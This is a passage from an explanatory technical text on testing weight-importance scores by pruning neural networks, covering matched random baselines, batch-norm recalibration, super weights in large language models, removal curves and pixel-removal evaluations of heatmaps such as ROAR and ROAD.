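Konishi and colleagues' results support a similar but weaker conclusion, because they did not match their random weights by layer or size.

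Even with a good baseline, deleting the highest-scored weights might do its damage through signal collapse. The network would then depend on those weights mainly to keep its activations varied enough for later layers to use. In networks with batch normalisation, recalibrating every copy can test this. If the copy without the highest-scored weights recovers to about the level of the matched random copy, most of the extra damage came from shifted statistics. If it stays near chance while the random copy does well, the deleted weights probably did something the rest of the network cannot do. The recalibration experiments above deleted only the smallest weights, so they do not show which outcome to expect.

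### Checks on a collapsed network

Four checks help to explain why a pruned network is near chance. None of them requires retraining.

| Check | How to do it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction histogram | Count how often the network predicts each class | One dominant class means a nearly constant answer; a wide spread means the network still responds to its input, but wrongly |
| Activation variance | Divide the variance in each layer by its value in the intact network | A steady decline suggests signal collapse; a sudden drop points to one damaged layer |
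| Recalibration | Recompute the stored batch-normalisation statistics on a few thousand unlabelled images | A large recovery means that much of the network's ability survived pruning |
| Per-layer counts | List how many weights each layer has left, and how many units have lost all their inputs | A nearly empty layer can block the signal whichever of its weights remain |

The last check matters most when a network has a very small layer. Biswas (2026) studied a network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, one harmless and 33 kinds of attack, in *Input-Layer Starvation*. The network's first layer has only 192 weights, or 0.7 per cent of those eligible for pruning. Deleting the smallest 80 per cent of weights in every layer left the first layer with 38 weights, and 46 per cent of its 64 filters lost every input.

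Accuracy fell by 16 points after pruning and a short period of further training. This understates the damage, because common types of traffic dominate overall accuracy. Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight, fell by half, from 0.542 to 0.271. When Biswas pruned the rest of the network in the same way but left the first layer intact, macro-F1 fell by only 0.013. So nearly all of the damage depended on deleting 154 weights in the first layer, out of more than 23,000 deleted across the network.

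Recalibrating the damaged network, with those 154 weights still missing, brought macro-F1 back to within 0.039 of its original value. The main fault was in the stored averages, which were wrong by up to 0.8 standard deviations in a few of the surviving channels. A check that compared only variances could have missed this, so the averages are worth comparing too.

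## Results in language models and the role of a few extreme weights

In the traffic classifier, deleting 154 weights in one small layer caused nearly all of the damage. In some language models, deleting a single weight out of billions can leave the model unable to write a sentence. If the highest-scored fraction contains such a weight, removing that fraction will break the model even if the other weights in it are unimportant.

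### Perplexity

A language model does not choose from a short list of classes. At each step it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and several continuations may be reasonable. Counting how often its first choice is right would ignore most of this information. Researchers therefore look at the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and summarise it as perplexity:

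perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives the i-th token, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. So does a model that gives the right tokens in a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32. The logarithm of perplexity is the usual training loss.

LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. Perplexity goes higher still when a broken model confidently predicts wrong tokens. Above 32,000, it is a poor measure of how much the model has lost. For example, in one series of tests on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, Zhang and colleagues got a perplexity of 72,594 after removing three groups of weights but 48,002 after removing five.

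Perplexities are also hard to compare between languages. The same model scores 6.8 on Arabic and 17.1 on Spanish, probably because its vocabulary splits Arabic into very short pieces that are easier to predict.

Task scores are easier to interpret, but they can miss severe damage. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted two weights from OLMo-7B, an open language model. Its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, a normalised damage of 0.27. The test counts the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, and a model that can no longer write may still rank four fixed options fairly well. When the model must write out code or a calculation, the chance score is close to zero and gibberish earns no marks.

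### Removing 3 per cent of LLaMA-2

Zhang and colleagues published one of the clearest three-way comparisons in a language model. They summed |w·g| during further training on Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, with 100,000 text samples per language. They then set 3 per cent of the weights in each matrix to zero and measured perplexity in 30 languages. The table shows two of the languages used for scoring, Arabic and Spanish, and two others.

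| Language and model | Intact | Lowest-scored 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Highest-scored 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, 7B | 6.77 | 6.77 | 7.90 | 127,208 |
| Arabic, 13B | 6.26 | 6.32 | 7.11 | 102,255 |
| Spanish, 7B | 17.08 | 17.08 | 18.98 | 51,941 |
| Spanish, 13B | 16.35 | 16.14 | 17.29 | 54,006 |
| Italian, 7B | 14.86 | 14.86 | 17.34 | 58,909 |
| Italian, 13B | 13.69 | 13.73 | 15.21 | 47,376 |
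| Japanese, 7B | 10.89 | 10.90 | 12.54 | 322,031 |
| Japanese, 13B | 10.07 | 10.14 | 11.66 | 75,236 |

The results follow the order a good score should produce, both in the two models and in languages not used for scoring. Removing the lowest-scored 3 per cent of the smaller model, roughly 200 million weights, made almost no difference. Removing the same number of random weights raised perplexity on Arabic by 17 per cent. Because the random weights were matched by matrix, differences between layers cannot explain the gaps, though differences in weight size could still explain part of them.

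The pattern was the same when the researchers removed 1 or 5 per cent, or used a tenth of the text for scoring. They concluded that about 1 per cent of the model's weights form a "core linguistic region".

### The case for a handful of weights

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds its results to. Each position in the list is called a dimension, and the 13-billion-weight model has 5,120 of them. Zhang and colleagues found that the highest-scored weights cluster in particular rows and columns of the matrices. Replacing the weights for one dimension with random values in every layer did far more damage for dimensions 2100 and 4743 than for any other they tried. It made almost no difference for dimensions 2800 and 4200, which were picked at random.

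They then changed a single learned normalisation weight. Before each block of calculations, the model rescales the list and multiplies each dimension by one of these weights. Resetting the weight for dimension 2100 in one early layer to its starting value of 1 raised perplexity on Chinese text from 5.9 to about 83,000. Multiplying it by 10 raised perplexity to 4,363, and multiplying it by 4 raised it to 258. The same changes to the weights for dimensions 2800 and 4200 had no noticeable effect. Neither did resetting or multiplying the weight for dimension 2100 one layer earlier, as Zhao and colleagues had reported in the group's previous paper.

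This shows how fragile the model is, but it is not quite a deletion test, because the reset probably made the weight much larger. Damage grew with the multiplier, and the reset did more damage than a tenfold increase, so the trained value was probably well below 0.1. The weights in the 3 per cent test also came from the matrices, which do not include the normalisation weights.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports more direct evidence, from deleting single weights in the matrices themselves. In the original Llama-7B, setting one weight to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. It also lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent; guessing would give about 29 per cent. Deleting 7,000 of the largest other weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy only to 69.2 per cent and raised perplexity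 only to 6.1.

Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight, and most of the models they examined had no more than three. They find super weights by looking for unusually large activations. The last matrix in each layer's feed-forward block multiplies a set of intermediate numbers by weights and adds the results to the list. If one intermediate number and one of its weights are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates an entry in the output. Running a single prompt is enough to show both spikes, and their positions in the matrix's input and output give the super weight's column and row, respectively.

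Later layers only add to the list, so the large activation persists through most of the model. Deleting the super weight shrank this activation by 75 per cent and shifted the model's predictions towards common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 per cent. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9 per cent. Restoring the large activation by hand recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

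The super weights in LLaMA-2 lie in the dimensions that stood out in the language experiments. In the 13-billion-weight model, the super weight feeds dimension 4743. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, independently found that this model has two very large activations, in dimensions 2100 and 4743. Setting both to zero in one layer raised perplexity from 4.9 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values instead changed nothing, because the activations are almost the same for every input. Since the model uses them as constants, it is doubtful that they hold knowledge of any language.

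A single super weight could produce most of the contrast in the 3 per cent test. Removing 3 per cent of weights at random has a 97 per cent chance of sparing any particular weight, and removing the lowest-scored weights would also spare the super weight. Removing the highest-scored weights would almost certainly delete it, because the loss depends on it so strongly. A score that ranked this one weight correctly and all the others at random could therefore still make removing the highest-scored weights more damaging than removing random ones. Such a score would not explain why removing the lowest-scored weights did less damage than removing random ones, so |w·g| must also contain some information about ordinary weights.

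### How far the problem extends

Large, recent models can also depend extremely heavily on a few weights. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, studied the two matrices that produce the intermediate numbers in a feed-forward block. In one early layer of Llama-3-8B, they set five rows of each matrix to zero, about 41,000 weights or 0.0005 per cent of the model. Average accuracy on five tasks fell from 73.0 to 39.4 per cent, about the level of guessing. When they instead kept only those rows of the two matrices, accuracy was 71.0 per cent, although this removed thousands of times as many weights. In Llama-3.1-405B, accuracy was 81.3 per cent for the intact model, 38.1 per cent with the first kind of deletion and 76.4 per cent with the second.

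Some models are less fragile than others. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting massive activations to zero severely damages LLaMA-2-7B, moderately damages Falcon-7B and has little effect on Falcon-2-11B. It found no reliable way to predict which models would be damaged. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts, also seem to be vulnerable. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small number of experts that are crucial to the model.

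Weight size alone is a poor way to find the critical weights. When Subramanian and colleagues deleted super weights at published positions in five models, all five collapsed, as measured by perplexity. In five other models they deleted the two largest weights instead, and perplexity did not change, staying at 9.51 in Llama-3.2-3B, for example. They take this as evidence that the super-weight effect is not universal, but the second group may have super weights that are not among the largest. Settling this would require searching those models for activation spikes.

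### Sparing the outlier dimensions

To test whether a few outliers might cause the whole collapse, Zhang and colleagues ranked dimensions by the total score of their weights and removed the top few from every layer, first with no exceptions and then leaving the two outlier dimensions untouched. The table gives perplexities for the 13-billion-weight model, which has a perplexity of about 5.9 before any removal.

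An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens and has several parts called heads. Its matrices can therefore be cut either by position within the heads or by dimension of the shared list.

| Weights removed | Top 5, no exceptions | Top 5, outliers spared | Top 10, no exceptions | Top 10, outliers spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, by position in the heads | 33.5 | 29.8 | 119 | 121 |
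| Attention, by dimension | 526 | 163 | 5,841 | 2,675 |
| Feed-forward, by dimension | 32,573 | 8.1 | 524,868 | 45.4 |
| Attention heads and last feed-forward matrix together | 41,841 | 591 | 62,580 | 513,998 |

The paper gives a different figure, 465,740, for the third entry in the last row, but either value means a total collapse.

In the feed-forward blocks, removing the outliers causes most of the damage. When ten dimensions were pruned, sparing the outliers reduced perplexity from about 525,000 to 45. One would expect the largest difference here, since the super weights lie in feed-forward matrices. Sparing the outliers made little difference when the cuts followed the attention heads.

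The last row supports the researchers' reply. With both outliers spared, removing ten dimensions still raised perplexity to 514,000, while removing ten random ones raised it only to 7.0. Adding the losses from the separate attention and feed-forward cuts would predict a perplexity of only about 940, even though the combined test removed less from the feed-forward blocks. The remaining weights evidently matter a great deal as a group.

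However, the reply only partly defends the 3 per cent result. These cuts removed whole rows and columns, about 14 million weights in the last case, whereas the original comparison removed scattered weights. Sparing two dimensions also does not protect any extreme weights elsewhere. In the 7-billion-weight model, the researchers spared dimensions 1512 and 2533, but Sun and colleagues found enormous activations in 1415 and 2533. That model still collapsed when the researchers removed only three dimensions across attention and feed-forward matrices, and the lack of protection for dimension 1415 may have contributed.

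The language-specific sets, one of which Zhang and colleagues tested on the Arabic exam, are better evidence that the score finds more than a few vital weights. Each set leaves out weights with extreme scores in the other languages, which should exclude most super weights. Removing the Russian set from the smaller model raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 on Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 on Ukrainian. Perplexity rose by no more than 10 per cent on any of the nine other languages in the table.

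Such selective damage is hard to explain as a general breakdown. The researchers suggest that Russian and Ukrainian suffer together because their grammar is similar. A shared alphabet could also explain it, and the Arabic results support this explanation. Removing the Arabic weights raised perplexity from 6.5 to 43.4 on Persian, which uses the Arabic script but belongs to a different language family.

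### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

Datta and colleagues focused on the weights with the most extreme scores. Their score, Weight-Adjusted Gradients, is the signed first-order estimate −w·g. They show that it also measures how sensitive the loss is to proportional changes in a weight. If a weight of 2 has a gradient of 0.1, its score is −0.2. Raising the weight by 1 per cent, or 0.02, increases the loss by about 0.002, which is 1 per cent of the score's size. Equivalently, w·g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size.

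They also prove that, among all small proportional changes of the same overall size, the one that raises the loss fastest changes each weight in proportion to its score. From this they argue that training leaves a language model in a delicate balance of scales, and that deleting high-scored weights upsets this balance. The theorem is a general property of gradients and would also hold for an untrained network. It covers only small changes, so the case for the score depends on the experiments.

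In LLaMA3.2-3B, deleting the roughly 1,500 weights with the most extreme importance scores, about one in two million, brought test results close to zero on most of the programming, mathematics and common-sense tests. The model collapsed whether the weights were chosen by the absolute value of their scores, from the positive extreme or from the negative extreme. The first-order estimate therefore finds sensitive weights, but it wrongly predicts that deleting those with the most negative scores will improve the model.

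The collapsed models failed in different ways, and not every failure was a loss of language. Qwen3-4B scored zero on a question about four siblings sharing $20 in two separate tests, each with 8,000 weights removed. When the removed weights were chosen by absolute value, the model repeated the name "Greg" over and over. When they came from the negative extreme, it wrote a fluent answer but divided by three.

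The deletion experiment's only comparisons are with weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone, and neither the main results nor the appendix includes a random condition. Random selection appears only in a separate experiment on storing some groups of weights at higher precision. LLaMA3.2-3B averaged 35.2 per cent on programming tests when those groups were chosen by the absolute score, against 29.2 per cent when they were chosen at random. For Gemma3-12B the difference was one point, which is within the noise.

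A uniform random condition would probably have added little. Removing a random 3 per cent of LLaMA-2's weights did only mild damage, and deleting 1,000 matched random weights in the sycophancy study had almost no effect. A random set matched by layer would be more useful, because most of the weights that Datta and colleagues selected are in the last layer. This comparison would show whether that layer is fragile in general or depends on these particular weights. Even then, all the damage might come from removing just a few of the 1,500 selected weights.

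### Testing a fraction without its extreme members

Deleting one super weight and, separately, 7,000 other large weights suggests a way to test any high-scored fraction. A researcher first identifies the fraction's most extreme weights. These should include the highest-scored weights in each matrix and any super weights found through activation spikes, since selecting by size alone can miss super weights. The researcher then deletes the extreme weights from one copy of the model, the rest of the fraction from a second copy and the whole fraction from a third. Each deletion needs its own random baseline, which removes the same number of weights from each matrix.

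| Extreme members deleted | Rest of the fraction deleted | Likely reading when deleting the whole fraction causes a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | About the same as matched random weights | The collapse depends on the few extreme weights |
| Little damage | Collapse | The model depends on the less extreme weights |
| Collapse | Collapse | Both groups contain weights the model needs |
| Little damage | Little damage | The two groups can replace each other, or their effects combine |

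The number of top-scored weights to spare from deletion is somewhat arbitrary, so it is better to try several, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Suppose that deleting 200 million high-scored weights raises perplexity from 7 to 100,000, but sparing the top 10 of them keeps it at 8.1, compared with 8.0 when matched random weights are deleted. The large increase then depends on about 10 weights, and calling the other 200 million a region would be unjustified. If perplexity still reaches 5,000 with the top 1,000 spared, the model depends on many more of the high-scored weights.

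Sparing a super weight may not preserve its effect. The weight multiplies a large intermediate number, and Oh and colleagues caused a collapse by deleting the rows that produce such numbers. If the pruned fraction includes those rows, the model can fail even with its super weight intact. One remedy is to hold the enormous activations at their usual values while deleting the rest of the fraction, since Sun and colleagues found that fixing them at their averages does no harm. If the pruned model then works normally, the collapse came from losing those few, nearly constant activations. If it still fails, the fraction contains other weights that the model needs.

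## Testing the whole ranking

The basic three-way comparison deletes every weight in a group at once, so two scores that select the same group get the same result even if they rank its weights differently. Sparing the top 10 or 100 weights in a pruned group tests part of that ranking.

Suppose a network has 100 weights and an accuracy of 90 per cent. Deleting ten of the weights one at a time lowers accuracy by 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 points, and the losses add up. Score A ranks these ten weights highest, in that order, and score B ranks them highest in the reverse order. Pruning the highest-scored 10 per cent leaves an accuracy of 30 per cent with either score, but pruning the highest-scored 3 per cent lowers accuracy by 38 points with score A and only 4 with score B. The order of the 80 weights in the middle has no effect on the results of pruning the highest-scored or lowest-scored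 10 per cent, since neither removes any of them.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) found something similar in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. It scores each feed-forward unit by a gradient-free estimate of the unit's local effect. Switching off the 20 top-scored units in every layer lowered average accuracy on six tasks from 60.6 to 37.1 per cent, while switching off random units left it at 60.4 per cent. When the paper switched off fewer than 30 units in the whole model, choosing those with the highest average score barely lowered accuracy (to 60.3 per cent), but choosing those whose scores differed most between task examples and random text lowered it to 42.8 per cent. The top-scored units clearly mattered as a group, but the average score was a poor guide to which individual units mattered.

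### Removal curves

A removal curve plots performance against the fraction of weights pruned, as in the test on the planetary-rover classifier. Each order of removal (highest-scored first, lowest-scored first and random) has its own curve. The highest-first curves would distinguish score A from score B. Both pass through 30 per cent accuracy when 10 per cent of the weights are gone, but A's falls steeply at the start and B's falls late.

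The area between the curves summarises the difference in one number. If P_low(f) and P_high(f) are the performance after removing a fraction f from the lowest-scored and highest-scored ends, then

area = ∫ (P_low(f) − P_high(f)) df, from f = 0 to f = 1.

In practice, one multiplies the width of each step by the average gap at its two ends and adds up the results. This table gives invented accuracies for a ten-class network.

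| Weights removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored first | 90 | 88 | 84 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Random order | 90 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| Highest-scored first | 90 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gap between lowest-first and highest-first | 0 | 58 | 69 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The first step contributes 0.2 × (0 + 58)/2 = 5.8 points. The other four contribute 12.7, 12.9, 9.0 and 3.0, so the area is 43.4 points, or 0.54 of the 80 points between intact accuracy and chance. A random ranking would have an area of about zero, and a backwards ranking a negative one. Of the 43.4 points, 25.6 lie above the random curve and 17.8 below it, so this ranking is better than random at both ends.

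Steps of 20 per cent would be far too coarse for a language model that collapses after losing two weights per million. The highest-first curve would already be at its lowest level by the first step, so the area between the curves would depend almost entirely on the lowest-first curve. Starting at one weight per million and increasing the pruned fraction tenfold at each step would show where the collapse begins.

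Even with fine steps, the highest-first curve is a poor test of the middle of the ranking, because the network may already be performing at chance once all the higher-scored weights are gone. The lowest-first curve is a better test, because the network may still be working when pruning reaches the middle. Deleting each band of the ranking separately from an intact copy of the network is better still.

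### Where the design comes from

Researchers first used this design on pixels. A heatmap scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a classifier's answer, and people often judged heatmaps by eye. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues proposed an objective test that alters parts of the image in the order given by the heatmap and records how the classifier responds.

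Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, replaced the pixels of small photographs with random colours, either highest-scored first, lowest-scored first or in random order. Averaged over 5,000 test images, the classifier's score fell fastest when the highest-scored pixels were replaced first. To compare versions of their heatmap method, they used only the area under the highest-first curve, which gives little information about the bottom of the ranking.

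In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) tested heatmaps for VMamba, a family of image classifiers, from both ends of the ranking. They replaced pixels with the average colour in steps of 10 per cent. The table gives the average areas for the smaller of their two models on 1,000 images they had not used to tune the method.

| Heatmap | Area under highest-first curve | Area under lowest-first curve | Area between |
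|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.47 | 5.48 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × pixel value | 5.40 | 5.51 | 0.12 |
| MambaLRP, an earlier method | 3.50 | 7.37 | 3.88 |
| MambaLIFT | 3.37 | 7.53 | 4.16 |

The second row shows the pixel version of the |w·g| score, which did hardly better than a random heatmap and, on the larger model, slightly worse. This is a reason to test the formula separately in each setting, though it does not settle how well |w·g| ranks weights.

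MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP also depended on what replaced the pixels. When Kakati and Puhan used a blurred copy of the image instead of the average colour, the lead nearly vanished on the smaller model and was indistinguishable from zero on the larger one. Tests on weights also require choosing a replacement, usually zero. Using the average instead can give a very different result, as Sun and colleagues found when they replaced two very large activations.

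Each image has its own heatmap, so a pixel test averages over a thousand or more rankings. A weight score usually gives only one ranking for the whole network, so testing several seeds is even more important.

### Correlation with measured single removals

Removal curves still show only the effect of deleting weights in groups. To check individual scores, a researcher can delete a sample of weights one at a time and correlate the changes in loss with the scores. The sample should include equal numbers from each band of scores, since a plain random sample of 1,000 weights from billions would almost certainly miss those with the most extreme scores.

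Spearman correlation suits this check because it compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Pearson correlation measures how close the values lie to a straight line, so a few extreme values can dominate it.

Molchanov and colleagues ran this check on filters, which are few enough to test one by one. They set each filter to zero in turn, measured the change in loss on a few thousand ImageNet images and compared it with several importance scores. For their best score, they treat each filter's normalised output as if it were multiplied by 1. Changing that multiplier to zero would remove the filter, so the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the multiplier is a first-order estimate of the filter's importance. The table gives Spearman correlations for this score and two others.

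| Score | ResNet-101, all layers together | ResNet-101, average within layers | VGG-11, all layers together | VGG-11, average within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, using a multiplier | 0.965 | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| First-order, summed over the filter's weights | 0.874 | 0.740 | 0.983 | 0.627 |
| Size of the filter's weights | 0.587 | 0.651 | 0.812 | 0.603 |

The first-order estimates did very well, but some of their high correlations come from differences between layers. On VGG-11, the summed score has a correlation of 0.98 across the network but only 0.63 within layers, barely above the correlation for weight size. The score is much better for identifying layers with important filters than for identifying those filters within a layer. A correlation for the whole network can therefore mislead in the same way as a random baseline that ignores layers.

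Small details of the estimate also affect the correlation. In ResNet-18, moving the multiplier from after normalisation to before it lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.30. The correlation probably fell because normalisation cancels a small change in a filter's scale but cannot make up for the loss of the whole filter.

In language models, removing one part often changes the loss too little to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) found that removing a single feed-forward unit from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights had a median effect of 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce. Rankings of the units by measured effect on two halves of the data had a Spearman correlation of only 0.06, which rose to 0.37 for groups of 30 units and 0.78 for groups of 100. No score can be expected to match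 single-unit measurements this inconsistent. Most single weights presumably have even smaller effects than whole units, though super weights are an exception.

Testing units in groups of similar rank avoids this problem. For Qwen3-1.7B, *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* divided the units of each layer into 122 bands by score and switched off one band at a time across all layers. The Pearson correlation between a band's average score and the change in loss was 0.71. Switching off the top band, about 0.8 per cent of the units, changed the loss 159 times as much as switching off units from the middle of the ranking. The correlation may be a poor measure of how well the scores order the other 121 bands, because the top band is so far ahead of them. A Spearman correlation would also have been useful.

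Gradient estimates can fail completely for activations. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a similar sentence in which two names had swapped places, then compared the measured effects with gradient estimates. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation was 0.006. Changing the rules for passing gradients backwards, for instance by treating the scale factor in each normalisation step as a constant, raised it to 0.956. This experiment replaced activations rather than deleting weights, but it shows that the high correlations from image classifiers may not hold in language models.

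### Why correlation and pruning results can disagree

A score can accurately predict the effect of single removals and still be a poor guide to which groups to remove. In Molchanov and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, Optimal Brain Damage scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the measured effects, but pruning by them worked poorly without retraining. For the correlation, they squared both the estimates and the measured changes in loss. For pruning, they ranked filters by the signed estimates, which put some sensitive filters at the bottom, as signed scores can in any pruning test.

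Interactions between weights would cause disagreement even without that mistake. Molchanov and colleagues also pruned ResNet-18 using a ranking of its filters by the measured effect of removing each one. Keeping the initial ranking throughout did clearly worse than measuring again after each round of pruning. The initial ranking matches the effects of single removals in the intact network by construction, so its failures must come from changes in what the remaining filters contribute.

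*OrthoReg* (2020) points to one likely cause in image networks. Filters in the same layer tend to produce highly correlated outputs, so two near-duplicates can both get low scores, and pruning is then likely to remove both.

Measuring again after each removal solves much of this problem, at least for small groups. In the 16-filter layer where Molchanov and colleagues tried every combination, removing the best combination of a few filters was not much better than repeatedly removing the least harmful filter and measuring again. But a removal curve for a score should keep the original ranking throughout, because recomputing the scores at every step tests a pruning procedure, which may do well even if the original ranking was poor.

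Mishra reports a more extreme disagreement in the reasoning model. Removing a whole group of 100 units raised the loss for 45 of 50 groups, although the effects of removing each unit alone added up to a fall in loss for all 50. He concludes that individual effects cancel out. Measurement error could also explain the result, because the individual effects were smaller than the rounding noise, and a slight consistent bias would become large when added up 100 times. Under either explanation, adding up single removals would have wrongly predicted that removing any of those 45 groups lowers the loss.

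When the two tests disagree, the one closer to the intended use is the better guide. Group removal suits someone planning to delete 20 per cent of a network, while single removal suits someone looking for the most important filter, provided the effects are large enough to measure. Neither test predicts what happens if the network is then retrained. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) found almost no correlation between the first-order scores of pruned weights and accuracy after retraining.

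### Needed and enough

Deleting the highest-scored weights tests whether the network needs them, while keeping only those weights tests whether they are enough on their own. A language model can collapse without a single super weight but could do nothing with that weight alone, so the weight is needed but not enough. If a network contained two complete copies of the same circuit, it could lose either copy because the other would be enough.

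| Delete the group | Keep only the group | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Network fails | Network works | The group is needed and enough |
| Network fails | Network fails | The group is needed but not enough |
| Network works | Network works | The group is enough, but the other weights can manage without it |
| Network works | Network fails | The group is neither needed nor enough |

A pair of removal curves includes both tests, because removing the lowest-scored 80 per cent of weights leaves only the highest-scored 20 per cent. In the invented series, accuracy is 30 per cent when the highest-scored 20 per cent are removed and 40 per cent when only they are kept, so the network depends heavily on them but also needs some of the rest. Tests on pixels are related in the same way. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that highest-first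 and lowest-first measures can be converted into measures based on deleting and inserting pixels.

*ExPLAIND* tests only whether its highest-scored weights are enough. It scores each weight by adding up how much the weight's changes during training contributed to the network's predictions. The test used a four-layer network that reached 93.6 per cent accuracy after training on 5,120 images of handwritten digits. The researchers deleted between 70 and 99 per cent of the eligible weights, a share called the sparsity level, and did not retrain the network.

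Across this range, test accuracy was comparable to that of an established method that prunes by weight size and retrains after each round, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact network's outputs was consistently lower. Achieving comparable accuracy without retraining is good evidence that the retained weights can produce most of the intact network's accuracy on their own. The lower divergence is less impressive, because retraining aims at correct answers and can move a network's outputs away from the original ones.

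The test doesn't include a random group of weights, so other groups of the same size might also be enough. A fairer baseline would keep as many random weights in each layer as the test does, and another would keep the largest weights, again without retraining.

A failed keep-only test can also be misleading, especially at 99 per cent sparsity, because signal collapse can make a group of weights look inadequate when it is sufficient. In a network with batch normalisation, recalibrating the normalisation statistics before measuring accuracy reduces this risk.

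## What removal cannot show about contribution or use

After weights are deleted, recalibration can correct only the averages and scales of activations, so later layers may still receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training. The damage from pruning therefore depends both on what the deleted weights contributed and on how much their removal disrupts the rest of the network.

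### Lost information and disruption

Suppose one of a unit's inputs is always between 4.9 and 5.1 and has a weight of 2, so it adds between 9.8 and 10.2 to the unit's sum. Deleting the weight lowers the sum by about 10, which could switch the unit off for every image. Yet the weight carried almost no information about the image, since adding a constant 10 instead would have had nearly the same effect.

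*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates the two effects for larger components of a network. It replaces a component's output with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. Zeroing and the best constant both remove all the component's information about the input, so any extra damage from zeroing comes from disrupting later computation, which the paper calls spoofing. For example, if zeroing raises the loss by 3 and the best constant raises it by 0.5, spoofing accounts for 2.5. It may also account for some of the remaining 0.5, because even the best constant may disrupt later computation.

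A similar correction for a single weight is to delete it and add its average contribution (10 in the example) to the unit's sum. Testing each pruned copy with and without this correction would show how much of the damage came from shifted averages. The correction is still needed when the random weights are matched by size, because two weights of equal size can have inputs with very different averages.

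### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers who test heatmaps by removing pixels have the same problem. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that the altered images are unlike anything the classifier trained on. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.5 per cent on the altered ones. A new classifier of the same design, trained from scratch on altered photographs, scored 63.5 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for ordinary training and testing. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and most of the drop without retraining happened because the images were unfamiliar to the classifier.

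ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from random starting weights, and compares their accuracy with that of networks trained on images missing random pixels. Three basic heatmap methods, including plain gradients, did no better than random selection.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores. Their artificial dataset shows why this matters. Each example has 16 features, only four of which contain the answer, and a much stronger noise signal runs through all 16. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they started removing the informative features.

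The ROAR paper counts this as a success for ROAR because it exposed a ranking that put the useless features at the top. But the original model probably used those features. They contain the noise without the answer, so a model can use them to subtract the noise from the other four features. If so, the quick drop reflected the trained model's reliance on them, while ROAR tested whether a new model could do without them.

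Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further problem with retraining, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. They trained a network only on maps of which pixels had been removed, and it classified almost 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

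Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, so that the gaps are hard to detect. They ranked eight heatmap methods with and without retraining. When they removed the highest-scored pixels first, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 with ROAD and 0.15 with a single fill colour. When they removed the lowest-scored pixels first, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.09. With ROAD, retraining made little difference to the ranking, and skipping it cut the running time by about 99 per cent.

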